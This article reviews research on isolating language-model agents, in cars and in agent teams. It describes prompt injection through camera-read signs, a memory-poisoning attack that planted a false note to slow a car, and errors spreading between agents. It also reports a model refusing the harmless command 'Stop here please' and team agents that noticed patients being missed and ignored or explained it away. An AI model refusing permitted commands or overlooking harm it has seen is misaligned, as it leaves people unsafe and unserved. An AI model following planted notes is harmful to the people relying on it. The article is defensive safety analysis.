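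Access to sensors creates another connection. In July 2026, Google used a Volvo EX60 to demonstrate an experimental version of Gemini that answers questions about the car's surroundings using the front camera. *Google just showed off Gemini's next big leap for cars* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Gemini receives camera access only after the user invokes it. This protects privacy, but text on a sign or a lorry could still reach the model and act as a prompt injection.

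### An experiment with spoken driving commands

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a language model receives spoken driving commands. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, used an open-source system called Talk2Drive, which transcribes the driver's speech and gives the text to a language model. The model then selects a script that would make the car change lanes, adjust its speed or stop.

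The test used 30 commands spoken into a laptop microphone, ten each for motorways, intersections and car parks, and was repeated with four models. No car was moving. The table gives the time between the spoken command and the selection of a script, and the distance a car would travel at 90 km/h during the longest delay.

| Model | Average | Longest | Distance in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
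| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 115 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 114 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 131 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Over 17.5 s | 105.1 s | 2.6 km |

Transcription took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds of this on average, so even an instant language model would not have made the system fast. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for this purpose. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one such model in one configuration, although they also gave up on testing a second because it was too slow. None of the four had a guaranteed maximum time, which is a more general problem.

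Some of the selected actions were more worrying than the delays. When the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the transcription for Claude Opus 4.5 was empty, and the model chose a lane change to the left. In another run, speech recognition reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to the word "you". The model still correctly chose to stop, but it cannot have based that choice on the driver's words. A fixed rule that discards empty or garbled transcriptions would have prevented the first error, but the system had none.

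GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, refused one request. When the driver said "Stop here please", it replied that it could not assist. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this one apparently refused a harmless one. In a car, such a refusal removes a way to stop. The other three models chose to stop, and Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules gave the same result. A carmaker could therefore use such rules to handle urgent commands without a language model.

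The models agreed with the keyword rules on 57% to 70% of commands, but this does not measure the models' accuracy, because the rules could be wrong. For "Please speed up", the rules called for a lane change to the left, which the driver had not requested, and all four models chose it too. The experiment shows that these failures can occur, but with only 30 commands it is too small to estimate how often they would occur on the road.

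### The safety argument that remained incomplete

Feakins and colleagues also tried to build the kind of assurance argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. They started from the claim that the feature is acceptably safe in a defined setting and focused on one hazard, late steering. The argument then split into two branches.

The first concerned delay, and to complete it a carmaker would have to show that the computing hardware, the choice of model and continuous monitoring keep response times short enough. The measured times were too long for most of the models.

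The second concerned value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour that matches human values and what people intend the system to do. The refusal to stop is a problem of this kind. The standard suggests several methods, including adversarial tests, a written specification of values and reward modelling, which trains a model on judgements of its answers. A carmaker that buys a closed model can test it and give it written instructions, but has little control over its training. The researchers could not show that choosing a model, testing it and giving it instructions was enough, and it was unclear how a monitor would recognize a misaligned command in time.

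This gap does not rule out all language models in cars, since a smaller model that the carmaker trains itself might satisfy more of the argument. But the two branches covered only one hazard, and a complete case would also have to address prompt injection and invented facts.

### Two agents and a layer of fixed checks

Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, propose an architecture in which no single component can interpret a request, choose a manoeuvre and approve it. It has three parts:

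- The personal agent talks to the user, remembers preferences and consults outside services. It produces a description of the user's goal, such as arriving early, but no driving action.
- The driving strategy agent combines that goal with traffic and road data and proposes an action, such as a target speed or a lane change.
- The safety check is a conventional program with fixed rules and no memory of earlier decisions. It tests each proposal against limits on collision distance, acceleration, road geometry and traffic law. It can approve the proposal, send it back for revision or substitute a more cautious one.

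Only approved proposals reach the conventional software that plans and controls the car's movement. The design resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple component checks a complex one. It works for some commands but not others.

**A command outside physical limits.** Suppose the driver says "Hurry up", and the driving strategy agent proposes 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, through a bend with a radius of 100 meters. The sideways acceleration would be

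v² / r = 25² / 100 = 6.25 m/s².

If the lateral acceleration limit is 4 m/s², the safety check rejects the proposal because the highest speed it allows on a curve with a 100 m radius is √(4 × 100) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The check uses only the speed, the radius and the limit, so the result is the same whether the proposal came from an impatient driver, a model's error or an attacker.

**A command can be permitted and still be wrong for the situation.** Suppose the car is on a straight road where traffic moves at 80 km/h, and the agent proposes slowing to 40 km/h. The safety check approves because the car can slow down gently, nothing is in its way and the new speed is below the limit. A lorry following 100 meters behind at 80 km/h would reach the car in nine seconds if its driver did not react.

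Eslami and Yu produced this kind of failure with agents based on the language model Llama 3.1. They added a false note to the personal agent's memory saying that the car should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal issues. Across eight driving scenarios, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, even when the driver was in a hurry. In a second test, they sent false information about roadworks and speed limits that appeared to come from roadside equipment. One target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h, and another, in a residential area, from 45 to 9 km/h. All of these speeds stayed within the safety check's limits. The researchers planted the false information themselves, so the tests do not show how easily an outsider could do it.

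A rule against driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic would push the car to go too fast in thick fog or with a damaged tyre, when the same 40 km/h would be right. The headlight rule is easier because the correct answer depends on two things the car can measure, darkness and movement. The correct speed also depends on why the car is slowing down, and the safety check does not receive that information.

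Eslami and Yu suggest comparing reported speed limits with maps and cameras, and recording which memories and messages influenced each proposal. The comparison could expose false roadworks but not a false note about the car's own condition, which the car could check against its diagnostic data. They also discuss a monitoring agent that would judge whether a proposal makes sense and report to the safety check without being able to override it. Such an agent might flag 40 km/h as odd, but the false note could mislead it too if it read from the same memory.

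The architecture assumes that the personal agent and the driving strategy agent are separate, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that shared resources or a shared computer could weaken this separation. To save memory, a carmaker might run both agents on one language model with one set of saved notes. The model could then use a false note about the driver's preferences when choosing a speed, without the note first passing through the personal agent's description of the goal.

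## Containing failures in AI agent systems

Agents that share a language model and a set of notes can mislead each other outside cars too. Developers now combine agents into teams that write software, answer questions or control devices in a building, and one agent can act on another's false statement. Vehicle engineers have methods for a similar problem, and some of them also apply to these teams.

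### Three kinds of interference between agents

Each kind of interference in ISO 26262 (memory, timing and information exchange) has a counterpart in agent systems.

An agent's working memory is its context, the text the model reads before writing its next output. The context holds instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls, and many agents also save notes for later sessions. A program on a chip has to write to the wrong address to corrupt another program's data, but ordinary text can have the same effect in a shared context. In *IsolateGPT* (2024), Wu, Roesner and colleagues installed two harmless apps on an assistant with a shared context. The fiction-writing app included instructions to be imaginative, and the symptom-diagnosis app included instructions to be factual. When a user reported fatigue and pain, the assistant mixed a fantasy story with medical advice.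 *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents it examined.

**Timing.** Agents share computing power and often a rate limit, the number of requests a provider accepts from one account in a given time. If a research agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up the limit, a fraud-detection agent on the same account has to wait. Fixed budgets help, as they do on a processor. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives tasks deadlines and quotas and stops any task that exceeds them. In tests with agents that overstepped their permissions or time limits, the system detected the fault in 35 of 36 runs, typically within about 0.2 seconds.

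**Information exchange.** Counters and checksums can catch late, repeated or missing messages between agents, as they can in vehicles, but they cannot catch a false statement, such as a wrong price that an agent copied from a web page. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases where one agent accepts another's erroneous output as valid input. These failures do not require a malfunction, unlike cascading failures in ISO 26262.

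### One model, one account, one orchestrator

Separating agents from each other does not remove the causes of failure that they share. Three are especially common in agent teams:

- **The model.** According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents that run on the same model tend to share blind spots, so they are less able to correct each other. Image networks that miss the same objects have a similar weakness. A team with a writer, a reviewer and a tester may consist of one model with three sets of instructions.
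- **The credentials.** These are the passwords and keys that let agents use other systems. If all agents use one account, a mistake by any of them can affect everything the account can reach. Blocking the account after a fault also stops the agents that were working properly.
- **The orchestrator.** This is the agent or program that divides up the work and passes on the results. Its mistakes can reach every agent that depends on it.

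In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents questions that required facts from several documents, and inserted a factual error either into the input that all agents read or into one agent's input. They tested three models, each in six kinds of team. On average, the shared error cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error in one agent's input cut it by about 2 to 4 points. Even the most accurate model lost 21 to 33 points to the shared error.

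### Five boundaries

The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) treats isolation as the organizing principle of agent safety. It argues that failures that look different often have the same cause, a loss of isolation at one of five boundaries.

| Boundary | What isolation requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | The user's text remains a request or data | A document pasted in for a summary changes the agent's rules |
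| Agent–tool | Tools return results but do not steer decisions | The agent treats a remark in a tool's output as an instruction |
| Agent–execution | Something checks a decision before it takes effect | The agent runs generated code that reads passwords it does not need |
| Agent–agent | A message from another agent is a contribution, not a command | An agent adopts a colleague's unverified claim |
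| System–environment | Web pages, e-mails and documents remain observations | A claim on a web page enters the agent's notes as an established fact |

Information has to cross these boundaries for the system to work, so Jing and colleagues define a contract for each boundary. The contract limits how far the system trusts the information, what authority and capabilities the information carries, and what stored data it can change. A transfer violates isolation only if it exceeds the contract.

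They assign each failure to the first boundary it violates and treat everything after that as propagation. If an agent saves a false claim from a web page as a fact and later buys the wrong part because of it, the failure belongs to the system–environment boundary, even though the money was lost at the agent–execution boundary. This rule helps engineers find where a failure began, but the best place to stop it may be further along. In the Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, FCA US fixed the receiving processor.

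Jing and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the first boundary takes judgment. They also find that tests for attacks at the user–agent and system–environment boundaries are fairly mature, while isolation between agents and recovery from corrupted notes have been studied less systematically. The scheme has no obvious place for timing faults or for a model that several agents share, so engineers would still need a separate analysis of common-cause failures.

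### A false calendar entry

Suppose three agents manage an office's meeting rooms. They share one context, one set of notes and one account that can edit the calendar, control the rooms and send e-mail. The board is due to meet in room 1 at 14:00, but the calendar tool wrongly returns room 2.

1. The planning agent writes "Board meeting, room 2, 14:00" in the shared notes.
2. The room agent reads the note and heats room 2. It finds a job interview booked there at the same time and deletes the booking to resolve the conflict.
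3. The message agent sees the note, a heated room and no other booking, which all seem to confirm each other. It sends 12 guests to room 2.

All three agents stayed within their permissions. Correcting the calendar afterward does not remove the false note, so the agents may act on it again.

Now suppose each agent has its own context and only the permissions it needs. The planning agent can read the calendar but not change it. The room agent can control heating and lights, and the message agent can write only to people on the invitation. The agents exchange short records with fixed fields for the meeting, room, time and source.

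1. The planning agent makes the same mistake, and its record passes every format check.
2. The room agent heats room 2 but cannot delete the interview, so it reports a conflict.
3. A fixed rule holds all messages about a meeting with an open conflict and asks a person to decide.

The office has heated the wrong room, but the interview is still booked and the guests have received no false message. Narrow permissions preserved the booking that exposed the error, but they did not detect the error themselves. If room 2 had been free, the guests would have gone to the wrong room unless the rule also required checking a second source, such as the original invitation.

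Zhan and colleagues enforce narrow permissions when one agent gives work to another. The second agent's permissions, its scope, must satisfy

scope(child) ⊆ grant(child) ∩ scope(parent)

The grant is what the administrator allows that agent to do in general, and ∩ means whatever both sets contain. If the planning agent may control the lights in rooms 1 to 3, and the administrator lets the room agent control lights and heating in room 2, the room agent can control only the lights in room 2 on this task. Permissions can therefore shrink but never grow as agents delegate work. The agents hold no device passwords. A separate program on each computer checks every action and carries it out.

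### How readily agents pass on errors

Zhan and colleagues tested a similar false calendar entry in an experiment with real lamps. A planning agent read a calendar and directed other agents that prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby. The researchers corrupted one booking, either where the planning agent read it or where one room's agent did. The agent that read the false booking accepted it in every run, with all six combinations of models they tried. In the runs with the model Qwen 3.8 where the planning agent read the false booking, at least six other agents worked from the corrupted plan.

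Reviewers did not reliably stop errors from spreading between AI agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six software frameworks for building agent teams. They gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-control role. The notice was in the first agent's instructions, which an agent has reason to trust, so an error in an ordinary message might spread less easily.

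Their mathematical model explains why errors spread faster in well-connected teams. Let β be the chance that one message persuades an agent to adopt the error. If k agents that already hold the error each send it a message, the chance that it adopts the error is

1 − (1 − β)^k

In teams where all agents talk to each other, the fitted probability that one message persuades an agent of an error was β = 0.37. At that rate, messages from three agents persuade it 75% of the time. The formula treats the messages as independent attempts, although all three may repeat the same original mistake. Agents also rarely corrected themselves, dropping the error at a fitted rate of at most 2.5% per round.

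In the two frameworks with a central orchestrator, an error that began with the orchestrator reached every agent. An error that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

But an orchestrator can also catch errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when a program joined the agents' outputs together without checking them, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central orchestrator checked them. These factors estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

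An orchestrator can filter out its workers' errors, but its own error can make several workers fail together, which is a common-cause failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Checking the plan with a different model or against fixed rules before any work begins would address the orchestrator's own mistakes.

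### Stopping an error that has already spread

Stopping an agent that produced a false result is often too late once other agents have read it. Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, records which agent read which output. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock uses these records to find the tasks that depend on it. It can then freeze all those tasks, or block only selected actions so the agents can continue with harmless work.

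The researchers compared this with the controls in A2A, Google's software for connecting agents. They used scripted programs instead of language models so that every method faced the same faults.

| Response to the alert | Runs with no further wrong action (of 42) | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 | 94% |
| Cancel all agents | 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, freeze all affected tasks | 42 | 83% |
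| Airlock, block selected actions | 42 | 100% |

The total running time stayed within 8.5% of A2A's. However, the researchers supplied the alerts in this comparison. Airlock's own detectors recognize an agent that exceeds its permissions or budget, but a false booking exceeds neither, so it must be detected another way. Airlock also cannot reverse actions that agents completed before the alert.

Airlock's central records became a bottleneck in larger systems. With 63 simulated sites on two computers, the records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided further wrong actions. However, Airlock detected that its information was incomplete and never reported the fault as contained.

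### What separate execution costs

Wu and colleagues' design, IsolateGPT, prevents some of this spread by giving each app its own copy of the model and its own context. A trusted hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and sends that app the data it needs. Apps can communicate only by sending requests in a defined format through the hub, with the user's consent. When the user reported fatigue and pain, only the diagnosis app answered.

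In another test, a user told a medical app about recent heart surgery and then asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the assistant passed the medical history to the travel app. IsolateGPT first asked the user for permission to share the stored data. When the user refused, the travel app received neither the medical history nor the user's name, and it could not complete the booking unless the user entered the missing details by hand.

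The researchers also ran 1,598 test attacks. On average, 20.2% succeeded against the assistant without isolation. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning. In those cases, protection depends on users heeding the warning, and the test did not measure how often they would.

IsolateGPT completed the test tasks as accurately as the system without isolation, but more slowly:

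| Type of request | Without isolation | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

IsolateGPT increased response time by under 30% for about three-quarters of user requests. These times exclude the seconds a user needs to read a permission request, because the researchers had the system approve permissions automatically. In a sample of the user requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

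Most of the delay came from the extra planning and data retrieval that each app's model had to do. Separating the programs themselves can add much less delay. *AgenTEE* (2026) describes a design that runs an agent and its model in two hardware-protected virtual machines. This increased response time by less than 5.15% over ordinary processes, although the tests used only small models. The hardware protection keeps other software out, but it does not stop the agent from treating a false message as true.

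Some newer designs focus on undoing damage. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeltaBox, which can save or restore an agent's state in a few milliseconds because it stores only what has changed. Another design groups an agent's actions into units that it can reverse completely. In its developers' tests, the design intercepted every high-risk command and every reversal succeeded.

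Methods that restore an earlier state suit files better than e-mails or payments, which they cannot undo. Repetition is another problem. When Zhan and colleagues returned a whole workflow to an earlier checkpoint and ran it again, the system repeated 111 tasks and 25 actions in the outside world.

### Why teams checked less than single agents

Dividing work among isolated agents can leave nobody checking the combined result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but the researchers chose the data so that no program could meet both goals. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers,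 all running on the same model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent therefore does not predict how a team with the same model will behave, and neither does testing the team on a different task.

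Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients and to fix the problem. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to others.

Across all models, a single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. When the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. These three behaviours explain about 84% of the gap. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

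Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and also made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. On the news task, this combination only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The study covered only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

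Carmakers start from safety goals for the whole vehicle for a similar reason. Testing one module can miss its effect on another, as in the Jeep Wrangler recall. But the successful remedy conflicts with narrow permissions, because an agent that can change any file can also damage any file. A designer could let the safety lead read and test everything but require approval for its changes, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not try this.

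### Where the analogy breaks down

Agents differ from vehicle functions in three ways that make isolation harder.

A brake program reads wheel speed as a number in a fixed field, so the value cannot act as a new rule about braking. A language model receives its instructions, documents, tool results and messages as text, and any of them can influence what it does next. Labels can mark where each passage came from, but the model may ignore them, whereas a memory management unit enforces the permissions in its tables on every access. Wu and colleagues point out that natural language is also harder to screen for harmful content than a conventional programming interface. Passing details such as rooms and times in fixed fields avoids much of this problem, but an agent that answers complaints has to read whatever customers write.

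Engineers also cannot bound an agent's behaviour as they can a brake controller's. They can show that an agent has no means of sending e-mail, but not that every e-mail it is allowed to send will be correct. As a partial substitute, Yu and colleagues measure how strongly each agent responds to errors in its input and combine the results to predict how errors will affect the whole team. Their predictions ranked the effects well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and measured values. But they state that these are estimates from observed runs, not certified bounds, so a safety case could not use them as it would a worst-case execution time.

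Finally, agents need broad access to be useful. A video player can work without access to the brakes, but an assistant that arranges a business trip needs the user's calendar, e-mail, payment details and perhaps earlier conversations. Wu and colleagues conclude that designers cannot simply run apps in sandboxes, which give them little access to anything outside. IsolateGPT asks the user for permission, but people who see many permission requests may stop reading them.

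These differences rule out a claim of full freedom from interference, but isolation still has some use. According to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy*, vehicle engineers must demonstrate that functions are independent in memory and time, and that any violation of that independence can be controlled. Agent designers can make progress on controlling violations even while false text still passes between agents, because a program outside the model can refuse an action without understanding the text that led to it.

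The lamp experiment supports this reply. After the alert, no wrong lamp command or room announcement took effect in any run that used Airlock. The researchers compared Airlock's records with the lamps' behaviour across all 161 runs. Each of the 1,870 lamp changes matched a command Airlock had approved, and none of the 704 commands it held back reached a lamp. When the planning agent had read the false booking, freezing everything affected also stopped an assistant from answering questions about the day's schedule. Blocking only lamp commands and announcements let the assistant answer five of six questions correctly. It got the sixth wrong because it still relied on the false booking.

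Such limits work only if every action has to pass through the program that enforces them, and designers have to account for repeated mistakes when setting them. An agent limited to 1,000 euros per invoice can still pay a false invoice for 900 euros, and if it gets stuck in a loop, it can pay that invoice a hundred times overnight. An additional limit of 5,000 euros a day would stop it after five payments.
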